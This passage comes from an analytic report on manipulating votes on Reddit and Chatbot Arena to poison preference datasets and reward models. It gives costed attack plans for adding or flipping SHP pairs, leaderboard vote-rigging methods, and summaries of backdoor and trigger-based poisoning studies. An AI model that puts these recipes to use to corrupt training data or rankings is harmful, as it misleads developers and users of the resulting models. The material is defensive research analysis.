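They also tried downvoting every new post in both subreddits as it appeared. Readers of r/worldnews speculated about who was responsible. The moderators of r/netsec discussed the problem sensibly and brought in Reddit's administrators, but identified only 20 of the 50 accounts. Desai and colleagues thought the accounts should have been much easier to spot. The accounts had voted together, signed up at similar times, used similar names and email domains, and connected through well-known proxy servers, which hide a user's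 real internet address. They had also earned very little karma, the points Reddit users get from other people's votes.

The test was a demonstration with no untouched comparison posts, so it does not show how the posts would have done without the manipulation. Reddit has also had more than a decade to improve its defences. Forum size clearly mattered. SHP uses subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers, so its smallest sources could be about as big as r/netsec was then. Thinkst's accounts voted on posts, which usually receive many more votes than comments do. Fifty accounts should therefore have more effect on comments, and the scores of two compared comments often differ by a few points.

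In *Manipulating Visibility of Political and Apolitical Threads on Reddit via Score Boosting*, Carman, Koerber and colleagues (2018) studied the same tactic in political and non-political threads.

Desai and colleagues also found a group of sock puppets that someone else was running. Disqus, a comment system used by CNN, Al Jazeera and many other news sites, let outsiders see which registered users had voted for a comment and when they had signed up. The researchers looked for comments whose voters had all joined at nearly the same time. They found 186 accounts that had posted 7,269 comments in four months, 1,487 of them duplicates. The accounts had similarly patterned names, had registered within seconds of one another, and upvoted each other's comments. Most of the comments were about the Middle East. The researchers never discovered who ran the accounts.

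Nobody outside Reddit could repeat that search there, because Reddit keeps voters' names private. The timing of votes can still raise suspicion. Bitcoin Magazine reported on data from a moderator of r/Bitcoin during a dispute over whether Bitcoin should allow larger blocks of transactions. Several prominent supporters of a fast change received upvotes almost instantly, while dozens of opponents received quick downvotes. The moderator thought such a clean split had to be politically motivated. But the data could not identify the voters, who may have had no connection to the users they helped.

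Mehta, State and colleagues simulated coordinated fake activity on Reddit. They point out that nobody can estimate the true impact of such activity without the platforms' own data. Outsiders presumably find the clumsier cases.

### Automated accounts and vote exchanges

Software runs automated accounts, so their owner doesn't have to log in to each one by hand. The accounts can react to a new comment within seconds, at any hour, but their regularity also reveals that they are automated. Sign-up checks limit their number, since creating each account may require solving a puzzle or confirming a phone number.

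Language models have made it easier to give such accounts a believable history. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) describes a University of Zurich experiment on r/changemyview, a subreddit for debates where users give awards to replies that change their minds. The researchers secretly ran accounts with invented identities and used AI to write their comments. Over about four months, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and won 137 awards, and the people they argued with reportedly did not notice. The experiment concerned comments, not votes, but an account that can hold a conversation for months is harder to recognize as one that exists only to vote.

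In a vote exchange, people agree to upvote one another's posts. This takes time rather than money, because members have to vote for others to earn votes for themselves. The accounts are real and may have long histories. But the same people keep voting for one another, often on subjects in which they have shown no other interest, and this pattern can expose the exchange. An informal version, where someone asks a few friends to upvote a new post, is much harder to distinguish from ordinary support. A few early votes may be enough, because ranking and herding can multiply them.

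### The price of votes and accounts

A buyer can skip this work by paying a seller who already controls the accounts. Novaknown collected sellers' advertised prices for Reddit on 2 November 2026. An upvote cost $0.02 and a downvote $0.01. A new account cost about $0.09, and one registered in 2022 about $0.56. Thinkst's accounts could give one post roughly fifty upvotes, which would cost a dollar at those prices.

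These prices come from advertisements, not test purchases, and sellers have an incentive to exaggerate what customers get. The prices don't show how many votes arrive, how many Reddit counts, or how many remain after a week. The seller of the two-cent upvotes delivers 50 an hour by default so that the rise looks natural. Slow delivery makes the votes less useful on comments in busy threads, where an upvote loses most of its effect within an hour.

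Research on other platforms makes such prices plausible. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, describes an index of the cost of verifying a fake account by text message. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. These averages cover many platforms, so Reddit's price may differ.

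Prices vary between countries largely because of SIM cards. Platforms that check phone numbers require one for every account, so sellers keep thousands of SIM cards. They can use one card on hundreds of platforms, which spreads its cost. In Japan and Australia, SIM cards are expensive and buyers face photo-ID rules. Virtual numbers are cheaper, but many platforms now block them. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another, mostly because of the difference between virtual and physical numbers. A working account may therefore cost several times its list price.

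The most thorough recent test of bought engagement comes from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) created 126 posts on seven platforms (not including Reddit) between September and November 2025 and bought engagement for them. About 30,000 fake accounts supplied 37,814 likes, 17,553 comments, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views. The researchers give a total of €252 both for this test and for a separate one with advertisements, so the price per like is uncertain but clearly very low.

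Sellers delivered about 76.5% of the orders within 72 hours, down from 96% in 2024. Four weeks after the purchase, 43% of the fake engagement was still online on X, 56% on YouTube, 79% on Facebook and all of it on Bluesky. The Russian network VKontakte removed 96% of the fake accounts, but 70% of the fake engagement remained. A platform can ban an account without removing its votes, and a dataset that copies the vote totals will then include them.

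Prices for fake comments seem to vary widely. Novaknown found one seller offering custom comments from older accounts at $0.20 each. Vijeh, in *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, found another charging $9.99 for one or $699.99 for a hundred. Someone who wants to add a new comment and push it above the others needs to buy both the comment and the votes, and the comment may well cost more.

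### What the manipulators want

Most of the known motives are commercial or political. Vice obtained documents from a sock-puppet operation that upvoted Reddit posts about particular cryptocurrencies, tried to get around the site's security, and offered its customers "access to thousands of potential investors". According to Novaknown, the Forbes journalist Jay McGregor paid an agency $200 in 2017 to push a fake story up Reddit, to show how easy it was.

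A newer aim of vote manipulation is to influence chatbots. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. In *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, Koebler (2026) reports that the moderators blamed the ban on companies that sell these products and had been secretly posting there so that chatbots would repeat their posts. Marketers call this practice answer engine optimisation. Novaknown estimates that about 40 cents would buy enough upvotes to bring a planted post into the range that chatbots tend to quote.

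It is hard to tell from public data how common such planting is. Vijeh, who runs a website for knife collectors, examined 51,129 comments from six knife subreddits and ranked 987 regular commenters by how often they named the same brand. The top 5%, 49 accounts, wrote 11.3% of the brand mentions in threads where someone asked what to buy. When Vijeh shuffled the commenters' names at random, the expected share was 7.9%. For one brand, the share was 31% against an expected 8%. But these accounts were on average 4.5 years old and active in 66 subreddits, similar to a comparison group. A few accounts write a disproportionate share of the recommendations, but the analysis can't determine whether they are paid promoters or devoted fans, who would produce the same pattern.

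The companies on r/biohackers were trying to influence the text a chatbot looks up rather than its training data. A chatbot with web search can fetch a Reddit thread while it prepares an answer and add the text to the user's question, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Koebler also reported in June on research that found 13 words of retrieved text on a site such as Reddit could fairly consistently get AI agents to pass on spam or scams. A company that plants a post can check within days whether chatbots repeat it, but the effect ends once they stop retrieving the thread.

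Manipulating training data is slower and less certain than manipulating web search. Someone has to collect the thread, include it in a dataset and train a model on it, which may take years or never happen. But the effect can outlast the thread, because deleting a post does not change a model that has already learned from it. In web search, votes can at most help a thread get noticed, whereas in a preference dataset they determine which answer the model is trained to prefer.

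Nothing in these cases suggests that anyone bought votes to change a preference dataset. A peptide seller would have little reason to try, since it could not know which threads a dataset builder would pick or whether the effort had worked. It is more likely that votes bought for ordinary advertising end up in a dataset by accident. The campaigns of 2026 cannot have affected SHP, which includes only posts from before 2023. But Thinkst's test and McGregor's purchase show that vote manipulation was already practical when people wrote much of that material. An attacker who wanted to poison preference data could use the same sellers and accounts.

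### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

The later effects of a fake vote are hard to trace on Reddit but much easier to trace on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a public ranking, and a high rank is valuable publicity for the company behind a model.

Each vote compares two answers, like a preference pair. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Developers use the same formula to train reward models, but the site fits a single number for each AI model and ignores the text of the answers. Anyone with the voting record can add a fake vote, recalculate the scores and see exactly what changed.

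In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested vote rigging on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. They used a copy to avoid contaminating the live site, whose operators they had warned in September 2024.

The obvious way to cheat is to vote for a favoured model whenever it appears. This is slow because the site had over 190 models, and each appeared in only about 1% of comparisons. Min and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that gaining one place this way takes more than 10,000 votes for a low-ranked model and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one.

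Their own method uses every comparison, including those without the favoured model. Suppose a cheat wants model T to overtake model R, which is one place above it. A vote against R lowers its score directly. A vote between two other models, X and Y, can also help. If R earned much of its score by beating Y, a vote for X over Y lowers Y's score, so R's wins over Y count for less and R's score falls slightly. The cheat works out which vote would most improve T's position and casts it.

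A simulated cheat who knew which models were answering and cast 20,000 votes, a little over 1% of the record, raised the favoured model by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 for the obvious method. Min and colleagues state that hundreds of rigged votes can be enough to improve a ranking, though their main simulations use thousands.

They then made cheating harder in several ways. The table shows the number of places gained, and the middle column gives the results for the best version of the obvious method.

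| Simulated difficulty | Voting only when the favoured model appears | Voting in every comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The cheat cannot identify the models in 10% of comparisons | 5 | 8 |
| The cheat cannot identify the models in 50% of comparisons | 3 | 4 to 6 |
| The favoured model never appears | 0 | 5 to 6 |
| Other people cast 100,000 votes in the meantime | 4 | 8 to 10 |

In practice, someone rigging votes has to guess which models wrote the two answers. Min and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 25 models by their style, and its top prediction was correct about 79% of the time. In a smaller simulation with these models and about 23,000 genuine votes, one version of their method raised a model by five places on average, and the other raised it by three. One older model, Vicuna-7B, rose from 21st to 12th.

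One of the three defences tested suspended any user who cast the same kind of vote many times in a row. Even when it allowed 100 identical votes before acting, it removed 80% of the gain for a cheat who abstained whenever the favoured model was missing. But a cheat can avoid suspension by varying those votes.

Another defence used a statistical test to find users whose votes differed from those of normal voters. It worked against several strategies, but when the cheat made about a fifth of the votes look normal, the test detected only 20% of cases and the cheat lost less than 15% of the gain.

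The last defence discarded votes that contradicted past results, regardless of who cast them. For example, if past results gave one model more than a 70% chance of beating another, the site would throw out a vote for the weaker one. The model the attackers were promoting still rose by six or seven places. This filter also discards honest votes, since a model with a 70% chance of winning should lose 30% of the time.

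Forums are easier to manipulate in one respect, because voters can see which comment they are helping, but they are also harder to protect with these methods. The first two defences need each voter's history, which Reddit has but SHP does not include. The third needs past results for each competitor. A model on Chatbot Arena may have thousands of earlier votes, but a Reddit comment competes only in its own thread, so a dataset builder has no earlier results to compare its score with.

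## How fake votes change the preference pairs

The rules a dataset's builders published determine how a fake vote changes it. The effect depends mainly on whether the builders used posting times. This is inferred from the rules, because nobody appears to have tested it by manipulating votes on a live forum and then rebuilding a preference dataset.

### Adding, removing and flipping pairs

Under SHP's timestamp rule, two comments form a pair only if the later one has the higher score. Fake votes can add a pair to the dataset by lifting the later comment above the earlier one, or remove a pair by pushing the later comment below it. They can't reverse a label, because the earlier comment can never be the preferred one.

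Some datasets, such as *StackExchange Paired* and the one Wang and colleagues built, ignore posting times. Any two answers with different scores can form a pair, so fake votes can change which one is labeled as preferred. If an answer trails by three points, three fake upvotes create a tie, which removes the pair, and a fourth makes it the preferred answer. Scores on Stack Exchange are usually so low that a handful of votes is enough to flip the label.

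A flip also does more to a reward model than an addition or a removal. Suppose the model correctly ranks two replies, with rewards of 1.5 and 0.5. As before, the slope of the loss is 0.27 for a correct label and 0.73 for a wrong one, and the two labels push the rewards in opposite directions. Removing the correct pair changes the total push by 0.27, and adding a wrong one changes it by 0.73. A flip does both, so it changes the total push by 1. This is true whatever the rewards are, because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1.

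### A thread with five comments

Suppose a thread has five top-level comments, A to E, in order of posting.

| Comment | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 40 | 12 | 9 | 15 | 3 |

The timestamp rule gives two pairs, in which D beats B and D beats C. None of the others scores higher than A or lower than E, so neither A nor E appears in the data.

Ten fake upvotes on E raise its score to 13. It now beats B and C, and the dataset gains two pairs that prefer E. Seven fake downvotes on D would instead lower its score to 8, below both B and C, and both genuine pairs would disappear. Six would be enough to remove them, since a tie with C doesn't count as a win.

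If the builder ignores posting times, the same five comments can form ten pairs, because all the scores differ. E's ten upvotes and D's seven downvotes now each flip two labels. There are still ten pairs afterwards, so counting them would not reveal the manipulation.

The price of a pair depends on how close together the other scores are. Under the timestamp rule, upvotes on E have these effects:

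| Fake upvotes on E | E's new score | Comments it beats | Votes per new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | C | 7 |
| 10 | 13 | B, C | 5 |
| 13 | 16 | B, C, D | 4.3 |
| 38 | 41 | A, B, C, D | 9.5 |

Under the timestamp rule, upvotes can't make A the preferred comment in a pair, because A was posted first. They can only keep it from losing to later comments. An attacker who understands the rule would post late and then buy votes.

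Downvotes can also create pairs, as long as the comment's score stays at or above SHP's minimum of 2. Ten downvotes on B take it from 12 to 2, so C, D and E all beat it, which makes four pairs in total with D's win over C. An eleventh downvote takes B to 1 and removes it from the data with all its pairs, leaving only D's win over C. Removing a comment with score s takes s − 1 downvotes, so a comment with a score of 2 needs only one. A single downvote on a post with the minimum score of 10 removes the whole thread.

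For Stack Exchange, SHP-2 excludes only answers with a score of exactly zero. One downvote therefore removes an answer with a score of 1, and a second brings it back with a score of −1.

### One comment in many pairs

SHP takes up to 50 comments from a thread, so one comment can enter up to 49 pairs. The last comment wins all 49 if it has the highest score, and the first loses all 49 if it has the lowest. A comment in the middle is in 49 pairs if it scores higher than every earlier comment and lower than every later one.

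This makes fake votes very effective in a long thread of low-scoring comments. Suppose 49 comments have scores between 2 and 5, and someone adds a fiftieth. It starts at 1 from its author's own vote, and five fake upvotes take it to 6. Those five votes create 49 pairs, or about one vote for every ten pairs. Real threads rarely yield this many. SHP's training set has about 349,000 pairs from 39,000 posts, an average of nine per post.

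Using one comment in 49 pairs is less useful to an attacker than planting 49 different comments, because the model trains on the same winning text each time. Stanford's dataset card warns that models easily overfit to comments that appear in many pairs, and suggests limiting the number of pairs from each post. One of Stanford's tests used a limit of five. With that limit, an attacker would need at least 700 threads to plant 3,500 pairs, compared with 72 if every thread yielded 49.

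Some dataset builders sample pairs at random, which makes the attacker's results less certain. A question with ten answers of different scores has 45 possible pairs. *StackExchange Paired* keeps at most ten pairs per question, so each flipped pair has a 22% chance of being kept.

### What 1% of SHP would cost

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added 3,500 pairs to SHP's training set, about 1% of its size. This was enough to make a reward model favour replies that praised or criticised a chosen target. They inserted the pairs directly into the data, so they needed no votes.

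In the five-comment thread, ten votes yielded two pairs. At that rate, 3,500 pairs would take 17,500 votes across 1,750 threads. Those votes would cost $350 at the two cents per upvote that Novaknown found advertised. The estimate assumes that every vote is delivered and none is removed, that the builder collects every thread, that other people's votes don't interfere, and that the comments already say what the attacker wants.

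**Cancelled votes.** Cancelling a few votes can remove a disproportionate share of the pairs. E beats B by a single point, so cancelling one of E's ten bought votes produces a tie and removes one of the two pairs. Cancelling four removes both. If Reddit cancelled half of all bought votes, the buyer would need 20 per thread to keep ten, and the bill would double to $700. Reddit's actual rate is unknown, and rates on other platforms vary too widely to support an estimate.

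The biggest problem with the estimate is probably that some manipulated threads would never enter the dataset. SHP favoured each subreddit's most popular posts, so most threads had little chance of being included. If it included only one manipulated thread in ten, the cost would rise tenfold.

An attacker could try to push a thread into the sample by upvoting the post itself. In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), a single upvote on a new Reddit post made it 7.9% more likely to reach a score of 1,000. That effect is far too small to rely on. Choosing threads that are already popular would be more reliable, but they tend to have high-scoring comments, and outscoring those takes many more votes than E needed.

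Some of the poisoned pairs would also fall outside the training set, which contains 90% of SHP's posts. The rest are split between validation and testing. To get 3,500 poisoned pairs into training, an attacker would therefore need to create about 11% more than that.

Genuine votes can help or hurt the attacker. A fake upvote on a new comment may attract some real ones, but readers may also downvote an obvious advertisement. Other comments keep gaining votes too, and if B gains one point, E only ties with it. Waiting until the thread goes quiet makes the result more predictable, but the fake votes then no longer attract real ones.

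Manipulation could take far fewer votes than the example suggests if the downvotes come early. Glenski and Weninger measured an average drop of 37.4% after one early downvote, which would take D from 15 to about 9. D would then no longer beat B and might not beat C. One early downvote might therefore have the same effect as six late ones, although that average is rough.

Fake votes can only change the ranking of existing comments. Few threads contain a helpful answer that praises a particular company, so an attacker usually has to supply one. Baumgärtner and colleagues had Google's language model PaLM 2 rewrite popular replies to mention a target, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees, in the desired tone. They generated eight versions for each prompt and discarded any that left out the target or were more than 1.5 times as long as the original. The results closely resembled the genuine replies.

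Their 3,500 pairs were of three types. For an attacker who wants praise for the target, SHP's rules would require a different sequence of posts for each:

| Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Pairs | What the attacker would have to do on a forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted praise | Ordinary reply | 2,000 | Post the praise after the ordinary reply and vote it higher |
| Planted praise | Planted criticism | 750 | Post the criticism first, then the praise, and give the praise more votes |
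| Ordinary reply | Planted criticism | 750 | Post the criticism before the ordinary reply appears, and keep its score lower |

Even the planted criticism needs at least one upvote to reach SHP's minimum score. For the last type, the attacker also has to post in the thread before the genuine commenter does. A simpler campaign could use only the first type.

Planting one comment in each of 1,750 threads would cost another $350 at $0.20 per custom comment, the lowest price Novaknown found, or $12,250 at the roughly $7 per comment that another seller charged. The next table uses the lower price. Its rates for revoked votes and sampled threads are round numbers chosen for illustration.

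| Assumptions | Threads | Votes bought | Cost of votes | Cost of comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote and thread counts | 1,750 | 17,500 | $350 | $350 | $700 |
| Half the votes are revoked | 1,750 | 35,000 | $700 | $350 | $1,050 |
| Half are revoked and one thread in ten is sampled | 17,500 | 350,000 | $7,000 | $3,500 | $10,500 |

Filtering pairs by score gap would raise the cost further. Stanford's card suggests that a model may learn better from pairs in which one comment has at least twice the other's score. E would then need 21 upvotes instead of ten to win its two pairs, raising the estimate from $350 to $735. Threads that yield more than two pairs would lower the estimate. The true figure could easily be ten times higher or several times lower than any row of the table, but it is probably within the budget of a medium-sized company. Placing hundreds of thousands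 of votes unnoticed seems harder than paying for them.

A small dataset is cheaper to poison. Kim and colleagues trained their mental health model on 4,390 pairs, so 1% is only 44 pairs. Each pair is more expensive to fake because they required a score gap of at least 15 points. Creating a pair from two comments with equal scores takes at least 15 votes, and reversing an existing pair takes at least 30. Even so, 44 new pairs would take 660 votes, or about $13, if 15 extra points were enough to put a comment in the top 2%, which they also required.

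The earlier training stage, in which the model imitates popular comments, had a lower threshold. It used the top three comments on each post, excluding any that scored below 2. In a thread with only a few replies, one fake upvote could turn a comment into an example for the model to copy.

### When the votes have to arrive

SHP is a finished file, so later votes cannot change its scores. An attacker can only target future datasets, and has to guess which threads their builders will collect and when.

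Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how much an attacker gains from knowing when training data is collected. Many language models learn from copies of Wikipedia, which publishes a snapshot of the English edition twice a month. The snapshot programs copy articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an article copied five hours into one snapshot will be copied about five hours into the next. Predictions made this way were usually right to within about 30 minutes.

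Editors normally remove vandalism quickly, but about 32% of the reversals took more than an hour. An attacker therefore needs to edit just before the snapshot, leaving editors little time to reverse the change. Carlini and colleagues called this frontrunning. They estimated from past edits, without changing any articles, that an attacker with the best timing could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

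Bought votes involve the same trade-off. A vote cast long before the crawl gives the platform time to cancel it, and a vote cast afterwards has no effect. The attacker knows less about the collection date than on Wikipedia, because builders of preference datasets don't need to publish a timetable, but exact timing matters less if fake votes last for weeks. The selection rules are easier to predict than the date. SHP-2 kept the timestamp rule, and an attacker preparing for a successor could reasonably expect it to use large advice forums and popular posts again.

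Carlini and colleagues also described an attack on datasets that list only web addresses, so that each user has to download the content. An attacker could have spent $60 on expired domains and replaced 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a large image dataset. SHP isn't exposed to this attack because it includes the comments and scores themselves. If a dataset listed only comment IDs and left users to fetch the current scores, votes cast after its release could change the labels.

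In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues considered an attacker who does not know the schedule and posts comments on as many websites as possible to get text into the data from which a model first learns language. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then replaced comments in saved copies of those pages with their own text and ran the copies through standard processing. The text survived extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of what remained passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds, so an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the data.

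The same method applies to votes, though the percentages don't carry over. The chance that bought votes affect a dataset is the chance that the builder samples the thread, times the chance that enough votes survive, times the chance that the pair passes the other filters. Nearly every Reddit thread accepts comments, so Graf and colleagues' biggest obstacle hardly applies there. The main obstacle on Reddit is that preference datasets use so few threads.

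In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Since then, people have begun to run poisoning tools openly. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) counts 151 data-poisoning actions by opponents of AI and traces the output of three tools to Common Crawl and a published training corpus. One of them, Poison Fountain, is a public feed of text aimed at language models. These tools put text on web pages and don't manipulate votes, but they show that some people now want to damage training data for its own sake.

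### Aimless and concentrated votes

Most fake votes have nothing to do with AI, and they skew a dataset in many different directions. Carlini and colleagues note that large neural networks tolerate a lot of random noise in their training data, but a tiny amount of deliberately chosen noise can cause specific errors.

Suppose readers prefer one kind of answer in 70% of comparisons, and aimless votes flip 1% of the labels at random. The preference in the dataset then falls to 69.6%. Random flips could reverse it only if they affected more than half the labels.

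Suppose 100 pairs each compare an answer that recommends a certain product with one that doesn't, and the recommending answer wins 40 of them. If someone injects 50 more pairs in which it wins, it then wins 90 of 150, or 60%, and the majority preference is reversed. Those 50 pairs would make up about 0.01% of a dataset the size of SHP.

Fake pairs' share of the whole dataset can therefore understate their share of the pairs on one topic. SHP's training set has 6,449 pairs from askdocs, the medical forum. Adding 350 fake pairs there would enlarge the whole training set by 0.1%, but they would make up about 5% of the forum's pairs. At the rate in the five-comment example, the votes would cost $35. The forum would have far fewer genuine pairs about a particular drug.

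It is less clear how far such a bias would spread beyond its own subject. Wang and colleagues concluded that human preferences carry over between subjects, because a model trained only on the mathematics site scored 83.3 on RewardBench, almost as high as the 84.4 for a model trained on all of Stack Exchange. But according to Stanford's card, a model trained on cooking questions will do badly on questions about cars. Both could be right if general qualities such as clarity carry over and knowledge of a subject does not. In that case, votes for one brand of supplement would mostly affect answers about supplements, but votes that consistently favoured a confident tone could affect answers about anything.

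## What poisoned pairs do to reward models and language models

Researchers who study poisoned preference data usually edit a dataset directly instead of manipulating votes. They train models on the edited data and compare them with models trained on the clean version. This measures what a given number of bad pairs can do, but it doesn't test whether an attacker could get those pairs into the data. Most of the simulated attackers can also do things that someone buying votes on Reddit can't.

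### Poisoning the Stanford dataset

The experiment closest to a vote campaign is by Baumgärtner and colleagues, who added their 3,500 pairs to SHP to make a language model praise or criticise a chosen target. In most of the pairs, the preferred reply was a planted one with the intended attitude, and the rejected reply was an ordinary one that had lost in the original data. The rest included planted replies with the opposite attitude, because a reward model might otherwise learn to give high scores to any mention of the target, good or bad.

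The reward model started from FLAN-T5 XL, a Google language model with 3 billion parameters that SHP's creators had also used. Six targets and two attitudes made 12 poisoned versions. The table shows how often the reward model gave the first reply in each comparison the higher score, averaged over targets and attitudes.

| Comparison | Clean SHP | Poisoned SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Original winner against original loser | 72.6% | 72.7% |
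| Planted reply against original loser | 79.9% | 94.7% |
| Planted reply against original winner | 64.7% | 89.8% |
| Planted reply against one with the opposite attitude | 49.3% | 91.7% |

The poison left accuracy on ordinary pairs unchanged (first row), so the check developers would normally run would not reveal it. The third row matters most for the attack, because the reward model came to prefer the planted reply to the original winner in about nine cases out of ten, even though the poisoned pairs never compared the two.

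The poison accounts for only about 25 points of that 89.8%. A reward model trained on clean data already chose the planted reply 64.7% of the time, presumably because it favored the polished text from Google's PaLM 2 over popular Reddit comments. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, where AI assistants also wrote the original replies, the clean model chose planted replies over original winners only 22.2% of the time. Poisoning raised this to 87.8%, but the attackers' pairs made up 4.6% of that data instead of 1%.

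### From the reward model to the language model

A poisoned reward model does harm only when someone uses it to train a language model. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter version of FLAN-T5 this way. They first trained it to imitate the most upvoted reply to each SHP prompt, with 2,000 planted replies making up about 5% of the examples. They then ran three rounds of best-of-N training, with 32 replies to each prompt.

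An attack counted as successful if the share of top-ranked replies that mentioned the target with the intended attitude kept rising and reached at least 10% after the third round. By that standard, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded across the two datasets. When the attacker wanted praise, the model praised the target in at least 95% of its top-ranked replies for four of the six targets on SHP and all six on Anthropic's data, even when the question had nothing to do with the target. Users would soon notice a chatbot that recommended Coca Cola in every reply, so a competent advertiser would want a weaker or more selective effect.

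Criticism was harder to plant than praise. In five of the failed attacks, the intended criticism appeared in at most 3% of replies after three rounds. On SHP, the reward models favoured planted criticism almost as strongly as planted praise (88.5% against 91.2%), so the difficulty was probably in getting the language model to write criticism at all.

A reward model can only choose among the replies it receives. Every attack succeeded when the language model already mentioned the target as intended in more than 5.3% of its replies before the first round. At that rate, a batch of 32 independent replies contains at least one suitable mention more than 80% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, only about 3% of batches would contain one.

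With one exception, attacks also failed unless the reward model was strongly biased, preferring planted replies to original winners at least 82.8% of the time. When a clean reward model ranked the poisoned language model's replies instead, it rarely chose those that mentioned the target until most of the replies did. Keeping the two models' training data separate can therefore help as a defence.

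The simulated attacker wrote the planted replies and could insert them anywhere in the dataset. A forum attacker who only votes can do neither, but one who also comments can supply the text. Votes may also let a forum attacker poison the imitation data. If a developer uses the top comment in each thread as an example to imitate, as Baumgärtner and colleagues did, votes that push a planted comment to the top poison both the imitation data and the preference data. Reaching the top takes more votes than outscoring one earlier comment. Kim and colleagues' mental health model also began by imitating highly scored comments.

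The models are small and old by today's standards. A reward model with 770 million parameters was also vulnerable, so the problem was not specific to the larger one, but these results are weak evidence about a modern model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Attacks that use a secret phrase

Much of the research concerns backdoors, where a model behaves normally until the prompt contains a trigger word or phrase. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), an early and influential example, describes a dishonest annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a secret word at the end, and marks the more harmful answer as better. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by adding the word to some prompts in Anthropic's harmlessness data and flipping the labels.

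Poisoning 0.5% of the data, 212 pairs, was enough to corrupt a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Its accuracy on prompts with the secret word fell from 73% to about 42%, so it preferred the harmful answer more often than not. On prompts without the word, accuracy stayed at about 74%.

The language model was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr trained it against the poisoned reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, and the backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the pairs were poisoned, ten times the share that corrupted the reward model. The threshold was the same for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. A share of 3% was enough if Rando and Tramèr ran the reinforcement learning for two passes over the prompts instead of one, or if all the poisoned prompts were about a single subject, murder. They suggest that reinforcement learning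 protects the model because the attacker can't label the text the model generates during this step.

A forum voter can't add a secret trigger word to other people's questions. Few would want to, since a trigger only helps an attacker who can get it into later prompts. A supplement company, for example, wants its product recommended when customers ask ordinary questions.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 language models trained with DPO, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one attack, they had an AI model rewrite the winning replies in 3% of Anthropic's preference pairs to mention a target (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration). The trigger was a short everyday question at the end of the prompt. They measured how much more often the poisoned model mentioned the target than a clean model did when the trigger was present.

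The average increase in mentions of the target ranged from less than 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9B to about 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model and 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model, while in the Yi family the larger model was slightly more resistant. The target mattered as much as the model. Llama-2-7B mentioned Trump 96 points more often than its clean version did, but Tesla only 4 points more often.

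Fu and colleagues also varied the poison ratio, the share of training examples that the attacker added or changed, from 0.01% to 5%. They found that the logarithm of the target's frequency rises roughly in a straight line with the ratio. For Tesla and Llama-3-8B, they fitted

log f = 143.37r − 7.41,

where f is the share of replies that mention Tesla and r is the poison ratio, both as fractions. The formula gives these values:

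| Poison ratio | Replies mentioning Tesla |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. In this example, however, poisoning 1% of the pairs makes mentions four times as common but still so rare that few users would ever see one. Most of the effect comes between poisoning ratios of 3% and 5%. The formula is only a rough guide, since the one for Trump and the same model gives an impossible 189% at a ratio of 3%.

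The choice of trigger made an even larger difference. Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla about 6 percentage points more often than the clean model when the trigger was the everyday question, and 97 points more often when it was a conspicuous computer command. A model can easily learn to respond to unusual text that appears in every poisoned prompt and nowhere else, but vote manipulation doesn't add such text. These success rates probably overstate the effect of the same share of manipulated forum pairs. The attack also rewrote replies that were already preferred, whereas a forum voter can't edit someone else's popular comment.

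In a second attack, Fu and colleagues flipped labels in 5% of another dataset, UltraFeedback, again with a trigger. This lowered the models' helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points but their honesty scores by at most 12. The researchers preferred to flip labels between replies of similar overall quality because these flips are harder to notice. On a forum, this would also save money because close scores take the fewest votes to reverse.

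### Flipping labels without a phrase

Attacks without a trigger resemble vote manipulation more closely, and they generally need much more poisoned data. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) compared attacks with and without a trigger in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, using DPO to train models with about 7 billion parameters on the same harmlessness data as Rando and Tramèr.

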